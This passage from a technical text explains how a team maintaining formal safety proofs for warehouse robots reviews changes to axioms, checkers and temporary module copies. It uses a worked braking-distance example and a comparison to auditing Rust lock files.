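| Event | Who reviews it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects an axiom | The test team and the owners of modules that use the axiom | Whether the new figure applies to this robot, and which proofs to redo |
| Developers find a soundness bug in the checker | The team's verification engineers | Whether the proof passes in a fixed version |
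| Two isolated modules gain a shared interface | Both owners and the engineer who assembles the specification | Whether one safety claim now depends on both versions |
| An exception expires | The manager who approved it and the owner of the copy | Whether to end it or justify a new one |
| The robots' work changes | The warehouse's operator and the test team | Whether the brake tests cover the new floor, load or speed |

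Suppose a new test shows that the robot's deceleration is only 1.5 m/s². Then neither version of Braking is true, and a robot moving at the certified 1.78 m/s needs about 1.06 m to stop. The team should withdraw the certificate and slow the robots before starting a new proof.

A program can easily find the affected certificates by searching every record for the hash of the old version of Braking, but somebody has to run it. When a Rust maintainer withdraws a release, Cargo stops choosing it for new projects, but projects whose lock files already list it can still use it. Rust programmers therefore run a separate tool that compares lock files with a list of known security flaws. A team with safety certificates could similarly check them every night against a list of withdrawn axioms and faulty checkers.

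The program could also watch for temporary copies that are becoming permanent. The signs include:

- a manager has renewed the exception more than once for the same reason
- new modules have started to import the copy
- someone has corrected the copy but not the original, or the reverse
- the copy's owner has left and nobody has taken over
- nobody has recently tried the module's proofs with the current version

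New imports of the copy are the most urgent sign, because each one makes the copy harder to remove. The team can block them automatically without affecting existing users. If the copy turns out to describe something different, such as braking on a wet floor, it should get its own name, owner and test report, and the exception can end.
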